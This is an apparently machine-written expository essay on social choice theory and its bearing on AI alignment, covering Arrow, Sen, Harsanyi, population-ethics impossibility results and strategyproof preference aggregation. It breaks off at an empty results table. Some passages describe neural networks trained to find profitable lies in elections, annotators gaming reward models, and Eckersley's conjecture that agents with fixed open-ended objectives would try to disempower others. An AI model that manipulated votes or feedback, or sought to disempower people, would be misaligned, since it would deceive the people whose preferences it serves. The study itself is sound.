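If there is a correct ranking, one way to choose is to pick the ranking most likely to be correct. Condorcet assumed that each voter judges each pair of alternatives correctly more often than not, and that errors are independent. Young showed in 1988 that, under these assumptions, Kemeny's rule picks the ranking most likely to be correct. If voters are right 60 per cent of the time, each extra pairwise vote that agrees with a ranking makes it 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely. In Condorcet's example of 60 voters whose majorities form a cycle, B over C over A agrees with 104 of the 180 pairwise votes, and A over B over C agrees with 100. With four more votes in agreement, the first ranking is about five times as likely to be correct as the second, if both seemed equally likely before the vote.

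With two alternatives, this approach leads to Condorcet's jury theorem, in which the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time. With 101 independent voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each is right 40 per cent of the time.

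The result depends mostly on the assumption that voters' errors are independent. A secret ballot prevents voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters share evidence, concepts and circumstances, so anything that misleads one of them is likely to mislead others. Suppose the evidence is sound in 80 per cent of cases and misleading in the rest, and each voter is right 70 per cent of the time when it is sound but only 20 per cent of the time when it is misleading. Each voter is then right 60 per cent of the time overall. A majority of 101 voters is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time, and even a million voters would do no better. If the voters' errors were independent, the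 majority of 101 would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

A unanimous group can be wrong because its members hold mistaken beliefs. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Arrow's unanimity condition would then make the duel the collective preference, even though the men's preferences rest on beliefs that cannot both be true.

### Noise or disagreement?

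The jury theorem assumes a correct answer, which could be a moral truth independent of human beings or a standard that a society settled on before the vote. Often the difficulty is that the question is ambiguous. A voter in a presidential election may be judging who would best serve the public or saying whom they want in office. Likewise, an annotator marking the better of two answers may be judging which is more accurate or saying which they like.

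The distinction affects what developers should do when annotators disagree. *Aggregation* treats disagreement both as a conflict of preferences that a rule must combine and as noise that developers can reduce, for instance by giving more weight to annotations of higher estimated quality. Suppose developers estimate quality by how often an annotator agrees with the others, and give the 45 half weight because they are in the minority. B's Borda score falls from 145 to 100, while A's stays at 110, so A now wins. This corrects an error if the 45 misunderstood the question, but if they wanted something different, it violates anonymity by giving each of them half a vote.

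Developers cannot always tell from the votes alone whether people disagree because some are mistaken or because their preferences differ. These 100 people hold only two of the six possible rankings of A, B and C, which is strong evidence against independent mistakes, since those would scatter people across all six. But 45 people who share a mistake cast the same votes as 45 people who share a preference. To tell the two apart, developers need other information, such as whether the 45 change their minds when someone points out a fact they had missed.

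## Do measurable, comparable utilities solve the problem?

Knowing how strongly people feel lets a group avoid Arrow's impossibility result only if it can also compare one person's gains or well-being with another's. It can then choose among several rules, such as adding up everyone's utility or protecting whoever is worst off, depending on which comparisons it trusts. Further impossibility theorems apply to decisions that affect how many people will exist, even if the group knows everyone's well-being exactly.

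Consider again the 100 people of whom 55 rank A over B over C and 45 rank B over C over A. Suppose each answer has a value to each person between 0, for a useless answer, and 1, for an ideal one. Here are two sets of values that fit these rankings:

| | Each of the 55 (A, B, C) | Each of the 45 (A, B, C) | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 55 | 94.5 |
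| Second case | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 1, 0.95 | 95.5 | 50.5 |

In the first case, the 55 who prefer A would be almost as happy with B, while A is useless to the 45 who prefer B, so B has the higher total utility. In the second case, the 45 would be almost as happy with A, while B is nearly useless to the 55, so A has the higher total. The rankings are the same in both cases, so developers who see only which answer each annotator prefers can't tell the cases apart, which can considerably reduce users' welfare.

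### From measuring to comparing

Economists can measure one person's utility by offering her gambles, a method from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Suppose we set the utility of an ideal answer at 1 and a useless one at 0. If she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the ideal answer and a 10 per cent chance of the useless one, B is worth 0.9 to her. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain that if her preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, she ranks all gambles by their average utility on this scale. But the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Multiplying all her utilities by ten, or adding three to each, describes her preferences equally well.

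This can change which option has the higher total. If we multiply the numbers from the 45 people by one tenth, A wins the first case by 55 to 54. The group therefore has to decide how much a unit for one of the 45 counts against a unit for one of the 55. People also have a reason to exaggerate their numbers if they know the group will add them up.

In 1970 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still holds when utilities are measurable but not comparable between people. Roberts (2006) explains why in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. A person's utilities show how strongly she prefers A to B only when that gap is compared with another, such as the gap between B and C. But under Arrow's independence condition, a rule for ranking A and B can't use information about C. Without another gap for comparison, utilities of 0 and 1 are equivalent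 to 0.4 and 0.41, so the rule can use only her ranking of the two options.

Sen argued in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, his 1998 Nobel lecture, that rough comparisons are often enough. We can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without knowing how to put everyone's utility on one exact scale. Rough comparisons are also enough for the 100 people. In the first case, B has the higher total if a unit for one of the 45 counts for at least an eighth of a unit for one of the 55. In the second, A has the higher total unless a unit for one of the 45 counts for more than eleven times as much as a unit for one of the 55. Anyone who is confident that the right figure lies between these limits can decide both cases.

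In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins helped persuade the profession that comparing different people's utilities had no scientific basis, because "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". John Harsanyi thought this exaggerated the difficulty. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of someone who can't use a concert ticket and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. The guess may be wrong, especially about a person from a very different background, but that doesn't make it meaningless. Harsanyi did allow that some comparisons may be impossible, such as those of how much other people really enjoy esoteric abstract art.

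Sen worried that even an accurate measure of people's satisfaction can hide how badly off they are, because people who live with long deprivation may learn to want little and to take pleasure in small things. He therefore preferred to compare people's *capabilities*, meaning their real opportunities to live well.

### The sum, the product and the worst-off

Sen's framework replaces each person's ranking of the alternatives with numbers for how well off she would be under each one. An assumption about what can be compared determines which changes to these numbers are meaningless, and an acceptable rule must not alter its ranking in response to such changes. When fewer comparisons are possible, a rule must ignore more changes, so fewer rules are acceptable.

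Suppose Ann and Bob must choose among three plans:

| Plan | Ann | Bob | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 7 | 3 | 10 | **21** | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The *utilitarian* rule picks X, which has the largest sum. The *worst-off rule*, which economists call maximin and associate with the philosopher John Rawls, picks Z, where the lower of the two numbers is highest. *Nash welfare*, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks Y, where the product of the numbers is largest. Doubling Bob's utility from 1 to 2 raises the product by as much as doubling Ann's from 10 to 20, so Nash welfare favours people who have little, though less strongly than the worst-off rule does.

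The next table shows what each rule picks after various changes to the numbers:

| Change | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | Y | Z |
| Double Bob's numbers | Y | Y | Y |
| Add 5 to Bob's numbers | X | X | Y |
| Take the square root of every number | Y | Y | Z |

Adding 5 to Bob's numbers never changes how the sum ranks the plans, because every plan's total rises by 5, but doubling his numbers can. Using the sum therefore requires comparing the size of people's gains and losses, but not who is better off. The worst-off rule requires comparing who is better off, but not the size of gains, so applying the same order-preserving change to everyone's numbers doesn't affect its ranking. The product's ranking doesn't depend on Bob's unit, but it does depend on where his zero is.

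Roberts surveys theorems that start from what can be compared and derive which rules are possible. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that if only gains and losses are comparable, any rule meeting the other Arrow conditions must follow a weighted sum of utilities, except perhaps when two sums are equal. If the rule also treats everyone alike, the weights must be equal. If only levels are comparable and the rule treats everyone alike, it must judge each alternative by the person in a fixed position, such as the best-off, the median or the worst-off. If it also gives people with less at least as much weight as people with more, it must judge by the worst-off person.

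The product does not appear in this list because it needs a zero point for each person's utility. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend it in *Welfarist Control Design*, a guide for engineers who automate shared systems, for cases where nobody can compare people's units but there is a natural benchmark, such as what each person gets if the service fails. The rule multiplies everyone's gains over that benchmark. This weakens independence, because the ranking of two alternatives now depends on a third, the benchmark, but the benchmark is always the same.

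Their example is an electricity grid that cannot carry all the solar power its customers could generate. An operator who minimises the total loss of power is using the sum, and one who minimises the largest individual loss is using the worst-off rule. An operator who maximises the product of the amounts that customers can still supply never cuts anyone off completely, because a single zero would make the product zero. An operator who only tries to reduce inequality can make everyone worse off. Hall and colleagues show that someone using the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, would choose losses of 3 and 3 over losses of 1 and 2, although the first pair is worse for both people.

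If both levels and gains are comparable, the group can use compromises such as average utility minus a penalty for inequality, but Roberts shows that its choice of rule is still more limited than one might expect. Suppose a rule counts utilities of 10 and 10 as equally good as 8 and 14. It must then count them as equally good as 9 and 12, and as 6 and 18, because a change of scale turns each of these unequal pairs into the others while leaving 10 and 10 as they are. So the rule can't give inequality more weight as inequality grows. It also can't make different trade-offs in a society where everyone is destitute than in one where everyone is rich. For that, it would need an independent standard, such as a level of well-being that counts as adequate.

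Even if we can rank people's gains and losses by size, we may not be able to compare their totals. Suppose Ann would gain more from a change than Bob would lose, and Bob would lose more than Cara. Bob and Cara together might still lose more than Ann would gain. To find out, someone has to put numbers on the gains and losses, and Roberts points out that these numbers come from comparisons with other alternatives. The scale therefore depends partly on information that independence excludes from the rule. Roberts proves that if a rule could use only the order of the gains and losses between the two alternatives being compared, it would have to count two people equally and ignore everyone else.

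All these rules also depend only on utility, so it makes no difference to them whether a decision is a person's private matter. Sen addressed this problem in a separate theorem on liberty.

### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reached the sum without starting from comparisons between people. The argument has three premises. Each person's preferences between gambles obey the axioms of expected utility theory, society's preferences obey them too, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everybody is. Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

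W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

If society also prefers any gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with two people. Measure Ann's and Bob's utilities from 0 to 1, and let W(a, s) be society's utility when Ann gets a and Bob gets s, with W(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
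| First toss | Ann gets a, Bob gets s | Both get 0 |
| Second toss | Ann gets a, Bob gets 0 | Ann gets 0, Bob gets s |

With either toss, Ann has an even chance of a or 0, and Bob has an even chance of s or 0. Neither cares which toss takes place, so society must be indifferent too. Since society values a gamble at its average utility, W(a, s) = W(a, 0) + W(0, s).

Next, suppose Bob gets 0 whatever happens. Ann is indifferent between getting a for certain and a gamble that gives her 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. Society must again be indifferent, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob, and putting the results together gives

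W(a, s) = a × W(1, 0) + s × W(0, 1).

This is a weighted sum. Ann's weight is the social value of giving her the best outcome while Bob gets the worst, and Bob's weight is the social value of giving him the best outcome while Ann gets the worst.

Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that someone who values equality in itself has a principled reason to reject the step that treats the two tosses as equally good. Suppose a and s are both 1. The first toss leaves Ann and Bob equal whichever way the coin lands, while the second always gives one of them the best outcome and the other the worst. Harsanyi's premises rule out valuing equality in itself, because they allow society to prefer one gamble to another only if the difference matters to somebody. The proof also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, so it doesn't cover people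 who disagree about the facts.

### What do the numbers measure?

Harsanyi thought this theorem justified utilitarianism. Sen replied in 1977 that it "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only a linear formula. The formula adds up numbers that describe people's choices between gambles, and these numbers may differ from the well-being that utilitarians want to add up.

Suppose that everyone's utility, as measured by their choices between gambles, is the square root of their well-being. They would then prefer 5 units of well-being for certain (a utility of about 2.2) to an even chance of 10 or nothing (about 1.6 on average). With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula adds up these square roots. If Ann and Bob have 5 units each, the total is about 4.5, but if one has 10 and the other has none, it is about 3.2. A utilitarian would consider these outcomes equally good, since both contain 10 units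 of well-being. In this case the formula supports *prioritarianism*, the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten and dividing his weight by ten leaves society's ranking unchanged. In the first case of the 55/45 example, some positive weights make A win and others make B win, and Harsanyi's premises allow both.

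The economist John Weymark surveyed and extended Sen's criticism in 1991, and philosophers and economists still disagree about how much of it is right. Greaves accepts the point about weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The principle makes utility the same function of well-being for everyone and gives everyone the same weight. But it requires comparing Ann's level of well-being with Bob's, which Harsanyi's original premises did not.

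The other part of the objection is that the numbers may not measure well-being. One of several replies is to adopt what the philosopher John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis: a gamble is better for someone exactly when it offers more well-being on average. Utility and well-being then match, and the theorem supports utilitarianism. But the hypothesis implies that an even chance of doubling your well-being or losing all of it is just as good for you as keeping what you have, which is hard to believe.

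Greaves argues that Sen's objection presupposes a scale that may never have existed. Before decision theory, people could say that one outcome was better for someone than another, but saying that one gain in well-being was twice as large as another may have had no settled meaning. If so, Harsanyi was free to use attitudes to gambles to give it one, and Greaves describes the dispute as "a semantic storm in a teacup". But prioritarians can still ask why attitudes to gambling should settle the meaning of a term that is then used to decide how much one person must give up for another.

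Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to answer Sen without redefining well-being. They imagine a classical utilitarian who already ranks certain outcomes by total well-being, and they assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that the utilitarian's measure of each person's well-being must then match the one derived from gambles, so anyone else who meets the conditions must use a weighted sum of well-being. The argument depends mainly on the assumption about gambles, which a critic can reject because no such extension exists if people are as cautious about their well-being as in the square-root example.

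Harsanyi's theorem therefore doesn't establish utilitarianism. It does show that anyone who accepts its premises along with impartiality must be exactly as averse to inequality between people as each person should be to risk in her own life.

### When the number of people can vary

Harsanyi noted that maximising total utility and maximising average utility are equivalent if the number of people is fixed. They differ when a decision affects how many people will exist, and in those cases both give results that many people reject.

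Suppose 100 people each have a well-being of 10, where 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Their total is 1,000. On the total view, it would be better to have 200,000 people with a well-being of 0.01 each, because their total is 2,000. Philosophers call this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. The average view avoids it but implies the *Sadistic Conclusion*, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good lives. For example, adding 100 people at 8 to the original 100 lowers the average to 9, while adding one person in torment, at −50, lowers it only to about 9.4.

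A cleverer formula won't satisfy everyone either. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of impossibility theorems about ranking populations. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents one with four conditions, which can be illustrated with numbers:

1. Some equal population with very high well-being, say 100 people at 10, is at least as good as any population with very low positive well-being, however large.
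2. Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse. So 100 people at 11 together with a huge crowd at 0.01 is at least as good as the original 100.
3. If the crowd is large enough, it is at least as good for all these people to be equal at 0.02.
4. If everyone in one equal population is better off than everyone in another of the same size, the first is better. So it would be better still for all of them to be at 0.03.

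By transitivity, the huge population at 0.03 is better than the 100 people at 10, which contradicts the first condition. The total view violates the first condition and the average view violates the second, so neither leads to the contradiction.

Eckersley, a computer scientist, considered this more serious for AI than Arrow's theorem, because it arises even when everyone's well-being is known and comparable. It also matters for fairly ordinary systems, such as a program that helps a hospital allocate money and doctors' time and so makes trade-offs between some people's length of life and other people's fertility. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem. If a neural network gives each outcome a single score, the scores rank all the outcomes, and the ranking must violate at least one of the conditions.

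Eckersley proposed that AI systems for high-stakes decisions should remain uncertain about their objectives. One way is to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. In a cycle like the one above, the system must leave at least two comparisons open, because if it settled all but one, transitivity would settle the last. Another way is to assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the n conditions in an n-step cycle, so the conditions' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one condition must have a probability of 1/n or more. For the four conditions above, that is at least 25 per cent. Such a system could act when one option is clearly the most likely to be best and otherwise ask a person.

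Eckersley also conjectured that powerful agents with objectives that are certain and open-ended would almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives would do so only in response to a broad threat. The paper proves neither claim.

Philosophers more often respond to these theorems by giving up one of the conditions. In 2008, for example, Michael Huemer argued for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build such an answer into an AI system while people disagree so much about it. But an uncertain system still has to act, and doing nothing also affects people. If it weighs the rival objectives by their probabilities and maximises the average, that average is a single objective, and the theorems apply to it. If it chooses at random, it will violate some of the conditions some of the time. If it asks for supervision, people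 make the decision, but Eckersley acknowledges that they can reproduce the same conflict when they compare options one pair at a time.

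## Can people be stopped from gaming the rule?

People can't be stopped entirely. When at least three alternatives can win, every rule that picks a winner from rankings either always follows one person's ballot or sometimes gives a better result to someone who lies. Designers can remove the incentive to lie by drawing lots, requiring payments or limiting the preferences people can express, but each remedy lowers welfare or relies on assumptions that may not hold. Several also fail if one person can vote many times. The same problems arise when a model is trained on the judgments of annotators who care how it behaves.

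### A lie that works and a reply that backfires

In the 55/45 profile, B wins the Borda count. The 55 people who prefer A already rank it first, so they can't give it more points, but they can take points away from B. The table shows what happens if 36 of them falsely rank B last, and what happens if the other side then replies:

| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 110 | 145 | 45 | B |
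| 36 of the 55 rank A, C, B | 110 | 109 | 81 | A |
| 30 of the 45 also rank C, B, A | 110 | 79 | 111 | C |

The first lie elects A, the favourite of the 55. The 45 can do nothing more for B, but they prefer C to A, so 30 of them have reason to move C to the top. C then wins, although all 100 people really prefer B to C. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) describes a similar case in an imaginary town of 209 voters, where lying elects an option that 202 of them like least.

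### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting a preference. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that hardly any voting rule has this property, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) gives an exact statement. If a rule picks one winner from every possible profile of rankings, and at least three alternatives can win, then either the result depends on only one voter, or in some profile a voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting.

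The theorem concerns a voter acting alone. No single voter can change the honest Borda result above. But if 35 of A's supporters rank B last, A and B tie on 110 points, and one more supporter can break the tie by doing the same.

The result follows from Arrow's theorem. Suppose a rule is strategyproof and allows every alternative to win. We can use it to build a collective ranking. To compare A with B, we move both to the top of everyone's list, keep each person's order between the two, and see which one the rule picks. Rearranging the alternatives further down can't affect this comparison. If one person's rearrangement changed the winner from B to A, she could get whichever of the two she prefers by reporting the order that produces it, even if her true order was the other one, so the rule wouldn't be strategyproof. The collective ranking therefore satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.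 It also satisfies unanimity and transitivity, so by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator, and the original rule always picks that person's favourite.

This is a second justification for independence of irrelevant alternatives, Arrow's most disputed condition. If a rule uses people's ranking of C as evidence of how strongly they feel about A and B, they have a reason to misreport where they rank C.

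The theorem does not apply when preferences are single-peaked or when there are only two alternatives, in which case majority rule is strategyproof. In the earlier library example, the five committee members want 10, 10, 20, 40 and 50 hours, and the median is 20. The member who wants 40 can't raise the median by asking for 50, and she would lower it by asking for 10. If the committee took the average instead, she could raise it from 26 to 28 by asking for 50.

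### Lotteries and payments

In 1977 Gibbard extended the result to rules that involve chance. He showed that a strategyproof rule must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on one voter's ballot or can elect only one of two fixed alternatives. Conitzer and Yokoo give two examples in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (2010). One picks two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them. The other picks one voter at random and elects her favourite. If the rule must also elect any alternative that everyone ranks first, only the second kind remains, which economists call *random dictatorship*.

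In the 55/45 profile, random dictatorship has a 55 per cent chance of electing A and a 45 per cent chance of electing B. Voters gain nothing by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins. But the result doesn't depend on how people feel about anything below their first choice, so a compromise that everyone ranks a close second can never win. In the first set of utilities from the previous section, A has a total value of 55 and B has 94.5, so random dictatorship achieves about 73 on average.

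Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a different solution in the early 1970s for cases where people can pay. Suppose having A instead of B is worth $50 to Ann, and having B instead of A is worth $20 to Bob and $15 to Cara. Clarke's rule chooses A, because 50 is more than 35, and charges Ann $35, which is what the others lose because she took part. Bob and Cara pay nothing. If A were worth only $30 to Ann, she could still get it by claiming $50, but she would pay $35 for something worth $30. Groves described the whole family of such payments, in which each person's net gain equals the group's total gain, apart from an amount that person can't influence. Each person therefore wants the group to choose the option worth the most in total.

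This works only if people's gains can be measured in money, and it gives more influence to those who can afford to pay more. The organiser also can't give Ann's $35 to Bob and Cara, because they would then have a reason to inflate their claims. Bob and Cara can still collude. If each claims $60, B wins by $120 to $50, and neither pays anything, because B would still win if either one had claimed nothing.

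### Making lies hard to find

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested in 1989 that a voting rule might be safe even if profitable lies exist, as long as nobody can find them. But their first result, as Faliszewski and Procaccia recount, was that such lies are easy to find under the Borda count and many other rules if a voter knows the other ballots. She puts her favourite first, then fills each lower place with any alternative that won't overtake her favourite from there. This method finds a ballot that makes her favourite win whenever one exists.

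They did find a rule that resists this method, a variant of pairwise voting with an elaborate tie-break. In 1991, Bartholdi and James Orlin showed that the single transferable vote resists it too. This rule repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices, so a small change to one ballot can alter the whole order of elimination. Finding a successful lie under either rule is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every case without the computing time growing explosively as alternatives are added. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

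NP-hardness guarantees only that some cases are difficult. With three alternatives, a voter can try all six possible ballots. In *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (2010), Walsh studied where the hard cases occur and became more doubtful that complexity is any barrier. Even the single transferable vote was easy to manipulate in Walsh's experiments, according to *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections* (2014).

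When a group tries to manipulate a vote, its size often matters more than its computing power. Faliszewski and Procaccia report that, under many common voting rules and fairly general assumptions about the votes, a group much larger than the square root of the number of voters can almost always manipulate the result, while a much smaller one almost never can. With a million voters, the threshold is around a thousand people.

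Mathematicians have also studied how often a lie would succeed if every voter chose a ranking at random. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that a random lie by a random voter succeeds with "non-negligible probability", unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners. In *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009), Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel proved that sets of rankings that give some voter a successful lie are similarly frequent with four or more alternatives, if the rule treats all alternatives alike. Mossel and Rácz proved this without that condition.

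These theorems are weaker than they sound. "Non-negligible" means that the probability shrinks as a power of the numbers of voters and alternatives rather than exponentially. For 100 voters and three alternatives, the minimum that Mossel and Rácz prove is below one in 10²⁵⁰. They didn't try to find the best possible minimum, and the true probability may be far higher, but the theorem doesn't show that chances to lie are common. Real votes also aren't random, and *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) points out that correlations between them could make manipulation very different in practice.

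The defence also depends on who is trying to manipulate the vote. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) justified it partly by arguing that the manipulators would be software agents without human intuition or the computing power to solve NP-hard problems. Faliszewski and Procaccia thought software agents made the threat worse, because such agents have the patience and computing power to analyse an election and no moral obligation to be honest. Researchers have since trained neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information about the other votes. *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024) notes that people could use such a network to help them lie. According to *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024), large enough networks learned to gain by lying under every rule examined, knowing only which alternative wins each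 pairwise vote.

Capable AI systems probably remove much of the practical protection against gaming the rule, which was that most voters had neither the skill nor the patience to work out which lie would help them. The worst cases of an NP-hard problem remain hard even for these systems. A liar would also still have to predict how others will vote, including how they will lie if they have AI assistants too. This uncertainty makes lying risky, but it doesn't protect the group from results like C's victory above.

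Some designers train a neural network to act as the rule and penalize it for the largest gain from lying that a search can find. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a weak search underestimates this gain, so a rule that seems safe in training can fail when someone finds a more profitable lie.

### Voters who can be copied

All these methods assume that each person votes once. Conitzer and Yokoo show what happens when people can take part under several names. If two people prefer B and one prefers A, the person who prefers A can open two more accounts and win by three votes to two. Random dictatorship has the same weakness, because if one of 100 people registers 100 extra accounts, her chance of being the dictator rises from 1 per cent to just over 50 per cent.

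Payments can also fail to prevent gaming when one person can bid under several names. In Conitzer and Yokoo's example, an auction sells two items that are useful only as a pair. One bidder offers $100 for the pair, so a second bidder, who values it at $80, should lose. Instead, she enters under two names and bids $80 for a different item under each. She wins both and pays $20 for each, the least either name could have bid and still won.

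A rule can be immune to duplicate votes, but only by ignoring almost everything people say. With two alternatives, the best such rule elects an alternative if the vote is unanimous and otherwise tosses a coin. If 100 people want A and one wants B, A and B have equal chances of winning. With more alternatives, the best rule draws two at random and applies the two-alternative rule to them.

Organisers need to check who is voting. The online poll for the "New Seven Wonders of the World" asked only for an email address and sold extra votes, and some of the totals were implausibly large. Demanding official identification would drive away people who want to remain anonymous. Puzzles that are hard for software can prevent programs from registering thousands of accounts, but they don't stop a person from opening a few by hand. They also stop working once software can solve them.

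Software delegates raise a more basic difficulty, because one person can, at little cost, run a thousand copies of a program that votes on her behalf. If every program had an equal vote, whoever ran the most copies would have the most power, so treating all voters alike is fair only if voters can't be copied. A group can instead give each person one vote, however many programs act for her, but it must then be able to tell people apart.

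### Annotators who want to steer the model

Annotators can also lie to influence a model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each annotator values an answer as a weighted sum of its features, using her own weights. In one of the paper's examples, if we call the two features brevity and warmth, one annotator cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. The first answer scores 1/2 on both features. The second scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth.

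If both annotators are honest, the first answer has a total value of 1 and the second 3/4, so a method that maximises total welfare picks the first. If the annotator who likes brevity instead labels as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes brevity, the first answer appears worthless to her, its total falls to 1/2, and the method picks the second. She gains, because the second answer is worth 3/4 to her and the first only 1/2. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single annotator can sometimes destroy almost all the achievable welfare by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

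Full protection can also greatly reduce welfare. A proof based on Gibbard's results shows that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. For example, if 100 annotators each have a different favourite answer but share a second choice that they like almost as much, the shared choice has a total value of nearly 100, while a dictator's favourite has a total value of about 1.

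Developers could pay annotators for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes that compare people's answers with one another when nobody can observe the truth. The simplest pays two annotators when they agree. But in the 55/45 profile, someone who prefers B is more likely to match a random colleague by choosing A, so this scheme would pay her to lie. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims to give honest workers more influence or payment over time. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments, which they consider impractical in many settings.

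Their alternative is approximately strategyproof. It fits a separate reward model to each annotator's labels and takes the median weight for each feature. Exaggeration has little effect on a median, as in the library example. The labels leave some uncertainty about these medians, so the method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible values. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided her comparisons cover the range of possible policies well.

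The guarantee requires that developers can adjust every feature independently, so that making answers briefer never limits how warm they can be. The brevity and warmth example does not meet this condition, because neither answer is both very brief and very warm.

The method also loses accuracy, by an amount that grows with √(d/k) + k√(d/n). The first term comes from using a median instead of an average. The second comes from estimating each annotator's weights separately, and if the number of annotators doubles, each must label four times as many comparisons to keep this term constant. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the loss disappears with enough annotators and labels. But this requires the median weight to approach the average, which it is not guaranteed to do. If 55 per cent of annotators give a feature a weight of 1 and 45 per cent give it −3, the average is −0.8 and the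 median is 1, however many annotators there are. Using the median then favours a majority with mild preferences over a minority with strong ones.

### One model as a random dictatorship

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask how to combine people's reported preferences, setting aside the problem of estimating them. They assume *linear utilities*, meaning that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. In their model, an AI system repeatedly chooses between two options. The system's *impact* is how much more of each feature it delivers, on average, than coin tosses would. Suppose its impact is +0.2 on brevity and −0.1 on warmth. Someone who gives brevity a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3 then gets 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so coin tosses would serve her better.

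The possible impacts form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it works as if each person had a menu of impacts determined by other people's reports. The rule deploys a single impact, which is the one each person likes best on their own menu. Lying can't help someone, because it can't add anything to their menu and can only make the rule choose something else from it.

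People can't gain by misreporting their preferences under majority voting on each of the system's choices, or under random dictatorship. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't exclude majority voting here because linear utilities rule out many of the preferences that the theorem allows.

A single model can implement random dictatorship, so developers do not need a separate model for each person or a draw for every query. Each person's ideal impact is a point in the convex set, so the average of these points is also in the set, and a single set of parameters can produce it exactly or as closely as developers like. For example, if 55 people want A and 45 want B on a single choice, the model gives A 55 per cent of the time.

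If the deployed model faces the same mix of choices as the annotators did, ordinary human-feedback training has the same effect as having the model follow a randomly chosen annotator each time. If annotators always mark the option they prefer, none of them can gain by lying. But the standard statistical model assumes that an annotator with a mild preference marks her preferred option only, say, 60 per cent of the time. She can then gain by marking it every time.

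Whether lying helps raters depends on how the system chooses its answers. Standard reward models rank answers by Borda score, so A's supporters could lower B's reward by marking C above B, as in the Borda example. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, this lie backfires because the system must still choose between B and C when those are the options. It would choose C more often, and A's supporters would lose more from this than they gained elsewhere. If developers instead train the system to give only its highest-scoring answer, it never gives C, so the lie does A's supporters no harm.

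Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted linear preferences to people's choices in four areas. They then calculated how much total welfare random dictatorship loses compared with the best possible model:

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Choices the linear model predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|
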